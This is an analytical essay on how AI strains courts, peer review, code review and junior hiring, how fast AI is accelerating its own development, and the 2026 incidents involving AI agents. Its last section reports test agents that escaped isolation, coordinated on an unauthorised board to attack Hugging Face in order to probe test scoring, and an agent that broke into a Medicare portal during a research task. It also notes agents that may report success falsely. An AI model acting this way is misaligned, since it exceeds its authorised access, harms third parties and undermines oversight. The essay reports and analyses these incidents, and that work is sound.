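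The best-known count of AI's effect on courts is a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris. It lists decisions about material that AI invented, mostly citations of nonexistent cases. At the end of 2025 it contained 712 decisions, about 90 per cent of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill (2026). The database grew by about five cases a day over that period, and the pace was roughly the same before and after about early May, when it had 1,398 cases.

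Many of the people who filed these citations had no lawyer, but lawyers, prosecutors and decision-makers have used them too. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Georgia suspended a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months and threw out the trial court's order in the case. A court in Québec annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist.

These figures are a poor measure of overload. The database includes only cases in which a court noticed and discussed the problem, so the true number of invented citations is higher by an unknown amount. But American federal courts alone receive hundreds of thousands of cases a year, so the known examples are a tiny share of cases. Judges have complained that false citations distract them from the merits, but that isn't evidence that courts can no longer cope. If court staff checked every citation in a random sample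 of filings and found few invented ones, and if cases took no longer than before, the burden would be minor.

Courts can also shift some of the checking back to the people who file. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new rule requiring filers to verify in their filings that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. Checking with another AI tool is less safe, since specialised legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers 17 to 33 per cent of the time in a 2025 study cited in the same article.

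### Papers and reviews

Academic journals and conferences face a similar problem. Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that reviewers used to treat a polished paper as proof of months of work, and good prose as a sign of good thinking. AI can now produce such prose on demand. Kostakos expects that AI will eventually write and review papers, and proposes that reviewers largely ignore the writing. His argument is about incentives, and he does not measure how many weak papers are getting through.

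Some reviewers already appear to use AI to save time. In November 2025 Nature reported that Pangram Labs, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, had examined about 76,000 reviews submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and classed 21 per cent as entirely AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, and the figure may not apply to other fields because machine-learning researchers probably use AI more than most academics.

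The AI conference AAAI tried official AI peer reviews for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that 53.9 per cent of survey respondents found them useful and 20.2 per cent did not. But about half thought the AI had missed points that a human reviewer would probably have caught.

The larger risk comes from using several AI reviewers at once. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature group of journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 per cent of the time, compared with 3.4 per cent for two human reviewers and 5.1 per cent for an AI and a human. Replacing one human reviewer with an AI therefore reduces the variety of criticism only slightly, but using three AI reviewers reduces it more.

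Overload can lead to correlated error. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates less accurate models because it marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer. An editor who uses AI to keep up with AI-written papers may therefore miss mistakes that both systems make.

### Code review at one company

The most detailed field measurements of overload come from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. The officer measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that have passed review and become part of the product. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

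By April 2026 developers were producing about twice as many pull requests each, and AI had written about 90 per cent of them. The total had grown 3.1 times since early 2025 but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check.

The company coped mostly by having AI do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Human reviews also became thinner. People left written comments on 39 per cent of pull requests at first but only 21 per cent by the end. Applied to every 100 pull requests in early 2025, and the 310 that replaced them, these shares give roughly the following numbers:

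| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

The amount of code that no person had reviewed rose about ninefold, even though people commented on more code than before. The company's target counted only merged pull requests, so it did not show this increase.

The product did not clearly get worse. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but it would not reveal undiscovered security holes or code that will be hard to maintain in five years. The company was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on spending, so most firms would probably see smaller changes. If several firms with less human review went years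 without more failures than similar firms, the loss of review would look harmless and some of the earlier review would look unnecessary.

Overload is harder to fix when the people who save time by using AI are outside the organisation that has to check the results. The software company controlled both the writing and the checking, so its managers could have hired reviewers or slowed the developers down. A court cannot tell the public to file less, and a journal cannot tell universities to stop rewarding researchers for the number of papers they publish.

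### Who trains the next experts?

Checking AI's work usually requires experience, and most people gain it by starting in a junior job. A firm that hires a beginner pays to train her, but a competitor may get the benefit. Suppose training costs $50,000, and the beginner's routine work during training is worth $20,000 more than her wages. Once trained, she will bring $80,000 in extra profit to whichever firm employs her, and there is an even chance that she will leave. The firm can expect $20,000 from her routine work and $40,000 later, which is $10,000 more than the training costs, so it hires her.

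Suppose AI can do the routine work for almost nothing, so a firm would lose $10,000 on average by hiring a trainee. The firm doesn't hire her, even though the industry as a whole would gain $30,000 from her training. If every firm reasons this way, each saves money now, but all of them eventually run short of experts.

Part of this problem is older than generative AI. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) cites a field experiment that the economist Amanda Pallais published in 2014. Hiring an inexperienced worker revealed the worker's ability to other employers too, so the firm that had taken the risk did not get most of the reward. Firms therefore hired fewer beginners than would have been best for everyone.

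Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for signs that AI has reduced junior jobs. They used payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month. From November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI. It grew by about 10 per cent in the less exposed ones. If the exposed group had kept pace it would stand at 110 instead of 89, so its employment is 19 per cent lower than it would have been. (Employment in those jobs has not itself fallen by 19 per cent.)

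The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025 and has widened since. It comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than firing more, and it is concentrated in jobs where people use AI to replace tasks. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of widespread job losses. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for the education that different jobs require, some of the differences began before ChatGPT, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys.

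### AI or remote work?

Lambert and Schindler think working from home deserves much of the blame. It makes beginners harder to supervise and gives them fewer chances to learn from colleagues. It also affects mostly the same jobs as AI. Across occupations, exposure to AI and exposure to remote work have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they ranked occupations identically. A study that measures only one may therefore pick up the effect of the other.

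The study covers 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. In separate tests, AI and remote work each appeared to explain a similar fall in the share of new hires who were juniors. In a joint test, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply, often to a level indistinguishable from zero. Firms and regions that had offered more remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also later hired relatively fewer juniors.

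The timing offers some support for this view. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming said that junior hiring appears to have started falling about six months before ChatGPT came out. If so, ChatGPT cannot have started the decline, though later AI could have made it worse.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that their gap persists when they control for remote work, including with Lambert and Schindler's own measure. Their study also tracks how many young people hold certain jobs up to mid-2026, while Lambert and Schindler's tracks the junior share of hiring up to 2025. Remote work spread mostly in 2020 and 2021, so it is a less obvious explanation for a gap that was still widening in 2026, unless firms have been slow to adjust. Remote work probably explains part of the early decline, but it is still unclear how much of the later widening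 is due to AI.

Unemployment figures have not settled whether AI is putting young people out of work. A Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysis, described by OPB, found that AI did not explain the rise in unemployment among younger workers. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen for young people with and without degrees, and infers that AI is probably not the cause. But *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) found that unemployment had risen by 0.55 percentage points among graduates in occupations more exposed to AI. It also found that the fall in the number of young workers in these occupations was mainly among those without degrees, which makes them a poor comparison group for judging AI's effect on graduates.

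The American survey behind the 0.55-point estimate classifies unemployed people by their last job, so someone who leaves university and never gets a first job as a programmer does not count as an unemployed programmer. If firms are hiring fewer beginners instead of dismissing staff, unemployment figures for particular occupations will miss many of the people affected.

The remedy depends on the cause. Lambert and Schindler are fairly optimistic because firms can learn to supervise and train people who work from home. They think AI would call for more dramatic policies. But a beginner whom nobody hires misses the same training in either case, so the supply of experts may be at risk even if AI is not the cause.

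The fall in young people's employment has been measured in the field, but AI's share of it is disputed, and the future shortage of experts is so far only predicted. Someone starting work at 23 in 2026 would normally be senior by the late 2030s, so the shortage would appear around then. It may never come if firms hire more beginners once experienced staff become expensive, or if people learn the work in some other way. Evidence should come earlier, as the missing beginners reach their late twenties. If employment of people aged 26 to 30 in jobs exposed to AI keeps pace with other jobs over the next few years, many of the missing beginners will have entered these jobs later.

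## Whether AI is improving itself faster than institutions adopt it

Professions, courts and schools can adjust to AI if it changes slowly enough, for example by finding new ways to train beginners. How long they have depends on how fast AI speeds up its own development and how fast organisations change the way they work. People who expect an intelligence explosion think AI is improving itself faster than organisations are changing. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption to hold back AI's effects, and to some extent the laboratories too. Until late 2026, most of the evidence about the laboratories came from the companies that own them.

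### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average between 2021 and 2025. Anthropic added that AI could not yet design and develop its own successor without people.

The amount of code is a poor measure of progress, because research has other steps. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how human review became the new bottleneck. Suppose writing code takes up half of a 100-day project and AI makes the coding eight times faster. The project now takes about 56 days, which is less than twice as fast. Even if the coding took no time, the project would take 50 days. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

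In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude, under human supervision, led less than 1 per cent of the company's AI research in February and 26 per cent in August. That is a steep rise, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these estimates.

Anthropic has set a threshold for this kind of acceleration in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the precautions it plans for more capable models. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic reaches the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if the cause is plausibly AI doing research, not faster growth in computing power or other inputs. In August Anthropic reported a less than twofold speed-up. In September,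 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the technical document that accompanies a new model), it still found no sustained doubling in the rate of progress that it could attribute to AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the card's estimate was a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

### An outside look at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, had staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

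METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence so far, but Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The main measurement left in public is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into one scale. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen much faster than before. How much faster depends on the calculation:

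| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier rate | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 | Anthropic |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 | Anthropic |
| Index, including unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | METR |
| Index, with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 | METR |
| Index, with every developer's models | 1.4 | METR |
| Index, allowing for one unusually large training run | 1.4 | Toby Ord |
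| All the evidence, including the redacted part | About 2 (plausibly 1.3 to 3) | METR |

METR did its own calculations, but it relied heavily on data that Anthropic supplied.

The philosopher Ord points out that Anthropic's model Mythos came from a much bigger training run than its predecessors, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, considers this objection the strongest she has seen. Mowshowitz agrees that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, but thinks the newer unreleased models rule this out. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies instead that test scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion. He may be right, but outsiders can't verify this.

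On the comparison with other developers, METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up with them, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than theirs. If Anthropic was catching up, some of its acceleration is weak evidence of how fast the field as a whole is improving.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, although other factors probably helped to start it in late 2025. If the pace of progress has doubled and that guess is right, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. If the total speed-up is 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range, AI alone has made it about 1.24 times as fast.

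Anthropic's September finding was soon out of date. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Rodriguez reports that, according to a later filing, it has met it.

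### From faster researchers to faster progress

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a much larger figure, estimating that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into them and because a faster employee does not make the whole company equally fast.

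Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that such a large figure could be consistent with AI progress only doubling in speed. AI capability depends on both training compute and better software. If each contributed half of the earlier growth, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate, since half of 1 plus half of 3 is 2.

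Researchers also need computers for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally and the supply of these computers stays fixed, tripling the rate of software improvement takes nine times as much labour (the square root of 9 is 3). Cotra allows for four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

The match with the polls is suggestive, but it depends on how much experiments are assumed to matter. If labour mattered twice as much as experiments, tripling the rate would take only about five times as much labour.

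### Whether the speed-up feeds on itself

In an intelligence explosion, progress would keep accelerating, not just double in pace. In the growth model, acceleration continues only if research effort grows faster than ideas get harder to find. If AI sped up researchers only once, progress could settle at a new, faster pace. Three years at double the old pace would bring six years' worth of progress. If the pace doubled every year, to two, four and then eight times the old rate, the same three years would bring 14. A single bend in a line of test scores is not enough to tell which is happening.

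Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. That fits METR's view, reported in CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training entirely by itself. Researchers use it mainly as an assistant. Rodriguez quotes one researcher as saying that people could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

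But METR also saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The finding counts somewhat against Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that laboratories will soon have to wait for results from the outside world. Still, the speed-up is for well-specified tasks, which a laboratory can most easily practise and mark without outside help.

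Forecasts that assume the trend continues are much more dramatic. In a paper published on 28 September 2026, 22 researchers tentatively extrapolate that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*. Such forecasts may also become harder to check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

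### How fast organisations adopt AI

About 18 per cent of American firms used AI in November 2025 and 22 per cent in July 2026, according to Census Bureau figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis cites in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, half of all firms would be using AI by early 2031. If METR is right, Anthropic made as much progress in the eight months from November 2025 to July 2026 as it would have made in about 16 months at its old pace.

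*The state of AI in 2026*, by the consultancy McKinsey, reports that 40 per cent of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents in 2026, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Yet the share reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37 per cent. These figures are self-reported by managers, but they suggest that firms can give AI more work without making more money from it.

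The wider economy also looked fairly ordinary. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) observed in May that American growth was average and unemployment was below 5 per cent. Employment and wages were still rising for radiologists, even though their jobs had recently seemed vulnerable to automation.

Narayanan and Kapoor explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why AI can reach people quickly and still change organisations slowly. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but a year later it apparently had only 200 million. Such early growth mostly shows how many curious people will try something new. The two also cite a survey in which most American doctors used AI, many of them for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 per cent in 2023 to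 12 per cent in 2024.

A doctor can start transcribing notes with AI without changing much else. But a hospital that wants AI to decide which patients a doctor sees first may need to connect its records, retrain staff, satisfy a regulator and settle who is liable for a mistake, and several groups have to agree. Firms also have to organise their own information, which Dataconomy, summarising an Anthropic report on adoption, lists as a main obstacle to using AI for complex work such as legal analysis. Earlier software has already made many of the easy savings, so AI may also speed up a step that was not causing delays.

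Such obstacles can last for decades. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of failing to modernise are plain.

Narayanan and Kapoor at first attributed the feeling that AI was spreading unusually fast to a cognitive bias, but have changed their minds. People adopted the internet gradually, as computers got cheaper and connections improved, and had often tried it at work before they bought it. A new AI feature can reach everyone on the same day, so people constantly have to decide whether to use it. That makes adoption feel much faster, even when most people decide against it.

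AI can spread faster than electricity did even if firms are slow to reorganise. In a 2025 report, Anthropic found that AI use was concentrated in a few places and a few tasks within firms, as with earlier technologies, but was spreading faster. Figures for the average firm are also a poor guide to AI companies, which can be the first to reorganise around their own models.

### Two claims on which both sides agreed

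In July 2025, people from both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. That November, Asterisk published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

They agreed on two conditional claims about strong AGI, meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top people, and do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. The first is that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. When AI automates one task, people move to another, and the parts of AI research that still need people limit the total speed-up. The second is that if strong AGI arrives and people deploy it within the next decade, AI will not be a normal technology, because strong AGI will also be better than people at moving to new tasks.

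A person can accept both claims and still expect either future. The two sides disagree about whether strong AGI will come soon. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build it in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from the real world at the world's pace. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will speed up dramatically once AI does all AI research. It adds that AI might stop being a normal technology somewhat before it reaches strong AGI.

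The claim about the period before strong AGI has held up fairly well for the economy but less well for research. Both sides expected partial automation to accelerate research, "but not dramatically so". Anthropic's policy calls a doubling of progress dramatic, and METR found a doubling while people were still directing the work. Both sides also expected AI to be unable to work alone for long periods, but Rodriguez notes that by late 2025 Anthropic was already claiming that Claude had run for more than 30 hours.

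### The joint forecasts and the results of 2026

The paper forecast that AI might saturate most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, meaning that it would match or beat human experts on all their tasks. The forecast covered ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles that people can solve without instructions. When the test came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.5 per cent. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September with the test makers' standard software around it, and 99.9 per cent with software that used features designed by OpenAI. The forecast was only that saturation was possible, so it could hardly have failed, but progress has been at least as fast as it allowed.

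In the statement, Narayanan and Kapoor repeated their warning that high scores would not mean that AI could do the corresponding jobs. Problems with SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, support the warning. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59 per cent had faulty tests that rejected correct answers, as Epoch AI describes in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). These faults could make scores too low, but models had also seen some of the problems in training, which could make scores too high.

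All the authors also thought that in early 2029 AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently. But in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had written, many with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. If most of the results are correct, the forecast is already wrong for mathematics, at least on a generous reading of "independently".

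In laboratory science it may still be right. Anthropic said in September that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

None of the authors would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. A travel agent might choose an inconvenient flight but would not book one to London by accident, whereas an AI system might fail and then report success. Such mistakes help explain how research might accelerate while a careful hospital still refuses to let AI work unsupervised.

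### The claim that nothing has been observed

El Louadi (2025) was much more sceptical in *Humanity in the Age of AI*. He found "exactly zero instances" in the record up to late 2025 of the intelligence explosion that Good had described. He wrote that experiments in self-improvement had made modest gains over one or two cycles and then levelled off, and that people had conceived every major advance in AI design.

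His count may still be right if the phenomenon is sustained improvement without people, since METR found that people were in charge of the work at Anthropic. The two graphs he used to show that progress was not accelerating are much weaker evidence.

El Louadi used a standard formula to predict how much AI's error should have fallen from 2012 to 2025, given the growth in computing power. His graph plots these predictions rather than measured results. The line falls smoothly, but it would do so whether or not AI was improving itself, because self-improvement would show up mainly as better software, which his calculation leaves out.

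The other compares rising research spending with gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Annual gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. But scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so gains in points can understate progress as scores rise. Improving from 90 to 95 halves a model's mistakes, just as improving from 80 to 90 does, but adds only half as many points. Rising effort would also not rule out an explosion, because progress in the growth model can accelerate while ideas get harder to find.

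El Louadi also quotes a review by McKenzie and colleagues that is missing from his reference list, which makes it hard to check. He acknowledges that his data end in 2025 and does not rule out later acceleration. METR estimates that Anthropic started to speed up in October, a month before the date on his paper, though outsiders could hardly have known it.

### What would change their minds

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if strong AGI arrives and people deploy it by about 2035, and that self-improvement would also count against it. They think that if they are wrong, they are probably wrong about nearly everything. But waiting for strong AGI to test their view would leave little time to prepare, so they plan to turn their public ranking of AI agents into an early-warning system that detects when agents become capable enough to transform particular fields. If agents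 reached that level and the fields then changed quickly, slow adoption would be a poor explanation of what was happening.

*AI 2027* names no comparable result that would refute it, although the forecasts behind it have changed. When the scenario was published, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for strong AGI was 2028, and Eli Lifland's and Thomas Larsen's were both 2031. By the joint statement, these had moved to 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively. The theory can still be tested. If AI took over all AI research and progress still sped up only a little, the proposed mechanism would be wrong. A few more years of slow adoption would be much weaker evidence against it, since most of the economy changes late in the scenario. The two groups said they were working together on measurements that could distinguish their predicted futures earlier.

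METR's assessment has moved some people towards the explosion view. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. He now says he was seriously wrong and thinks superintelligence within one or two years is much more likely than he did before. Shlegeris puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three.

El Louadi asked for "concrete, replicable evidence", but METR's public report falls short of that because the most important data are missing, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.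 He also promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks, but outsiders will be unable to check that either if it leaves out the same details.

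## Whether the 2026 agent incidents were institutional failures or losses of control

Outsiders also depend on AI companies to learn what happens during tests. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing or training had got into other organisations' computers without permission, and Anthropic reported similar incidents. One can call these incidents losses of control, because the agents did things nobody had asked them to do, and also institutional failures, because people ran the tests with weak safeguards and took months to tell one of the victims. If both descriptions are right, it will be hard to separate the risks of powerful AI from the risks of careless organisations.

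### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack between 11 and 13 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

The agents were taking a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) describes how about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they did so mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

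### The Medicare portal

The Australian case began on 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), while an OpenAI agent was doing a more innocent task, researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent tried to get non-public data from a national health institute and failed. It then opened public and non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent read patients' records, deleted data or kept access.

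OpenAI discovered the breach in August, while re-examining old test and training runs because of the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September it emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Staff checked that inbox once a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian. In Australian dates, the delays were:

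| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| From the email to the first time staff read it | 10 to 11 September | 1 |
| From that reading to confirmation of the weakness | 11 to 15 September | 4 |
| From confirmation to the agency's first request to OpenAI for details | 15 to 22 September | 7 |

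83 of the 95 days passed before OpenAI told anyone in the government. It may have recorded the breach slightly before 12 August, which would shorten the first delay and lengthen the second. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

### What the agents did unasked

The Medicare case is better evidence for a loss of control than the Hugging Face attack, although the attack was larger. The agents in the July attack were taking a hacking test, so they were supposed to break into something and went wrong mainly in their choice of target. The Medicare task was research on medical spending, which doesn't require breaking into anything. PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, the brief that the Australian prime minister's department wrote for an official review, calls the Medicare episode "mis-aligned activity during an internet research task".

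Instrumental convergence predicts behaviour of this kind. An agent that has to answer a question will do better with more data, and a locked file may contain some. UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026) quotes Yan Xiang, a professor of cybersecurity at Monash University, as saying that an agent must treat a closed door as a boundary and not a puzzle. The Hugging Face attack raises the further worry that a developer who tests agents one at a time could miss what hundreds do together.

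Still, the agents fell well short of the machines in Bostrom's argument. An agent gathering power for later use would have had reason to keep its access to the portal, and OpenAI's own review found no sign that this one had kept it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the breach was "not super-sophisticated".

It is hard to say how often agents behave like this. OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, and OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. If there were 100 incidents in two billion runs, the rate would be one in 20 million. But the rate among agents that had the chance to leave their task could be much higher, because many runs may have offered no such chance and OpenAI was still searching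 records back to November 2025.

### What the organisations failed to do

Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the agent that entered the Medicare portal was an internal model without the safeguards OpenAI applies to its public products. OpenAI therefore knew how to restrain its models better than it restrained this one. Anthropic's incidents also started with human mistakes. Its models breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

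Developers can also hire outside companies to run tests, and a contractor that worked for several developers could repeat one mistake at all of them, much as a shared hiring model can reject the same person at several firms. To tell whether a contractor or a developer was at fault, one would need to know who set up each test and who was supposed to check that the agents could not reach real systems.

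Commercial pressure is a plausible cause but harder to demonstrate. By October OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day examining old runs, and Kwon said the share of its computing power devoted to making models behave as intended had "substantially increased", to a low double-digit percentage. It could presumably have spent more on this earlier, leaving less for its products. That is evidence about its priorities, but it does not show that anyone left out a safeguard for commercial reasons.

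Kwon explained the late notice by saying OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for its models' unauthorised access and for its handling of the response. It had apparently broken no duty to report, because OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the inquiry that they could decide for themselves whether to notify anyone (The Standard, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*).

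It is less clear whether the breach itself was illegal. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says the agent broke no current law. But it also reports that the Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so neither the police nor a court had tested that claim.

The victim had weaknesses too. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent its email. Two years earlier, the national auditor had judged Services Australia's arrangements for handling cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024). The government had also warned its agencies to fix neglected security basics because AI was cutting the time an attack takes from days to hours, according to iTnews'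 *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. OpenAI's email about an open weakness went unread for almost 36 hours, and Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, later said that attackers now exploit a newly detected weakness within about ten.

None of this explains why the agent tried to get in. A better-run agency might have kept it out or noticed it sooner, but the agent would still have tried.

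### The official review

Australia's rapid review could have divided the blame between the model and the organisations. Its terms of reference covered reporting duties, coordination within government, the obligations of AI companies, the adequacy of the law and the security of government networks. These are all institutional questions, although the brief described the cause as misaligned activity.

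On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese released 18 recommendations and accepted them all. One is that the government consider compulsory reporting, within a time limit, of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Read literally, this could require a company to report an agent that exceeded its instructions but harmed nobody outside the company. The recommendations do not yet create a duty or set a starting date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

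Another recommendation is to create a crime of "failure to prevent". Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) explains that a company would commit this crime if an AI model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. A prosecutor would therefore have to prove both the model's harmful conduct and the company's failure to take those steps.

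The government has not published the full report, and Albanese suggested national security was the reason. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the report made clear that Australia has "really good cybersecurity protections in place right now". Until the report comes out, nobody outside the government can tell whether the review found that the portal was well protected in June, or only after staff had repaired it.

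### The four questions applied to both cases

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Would it occur if AI capability stopped at today's level? | Yes | Yes |
| Must the AI pursue aims of its own? | No, but the agents went outside the test | No, but the agent went outside its task |
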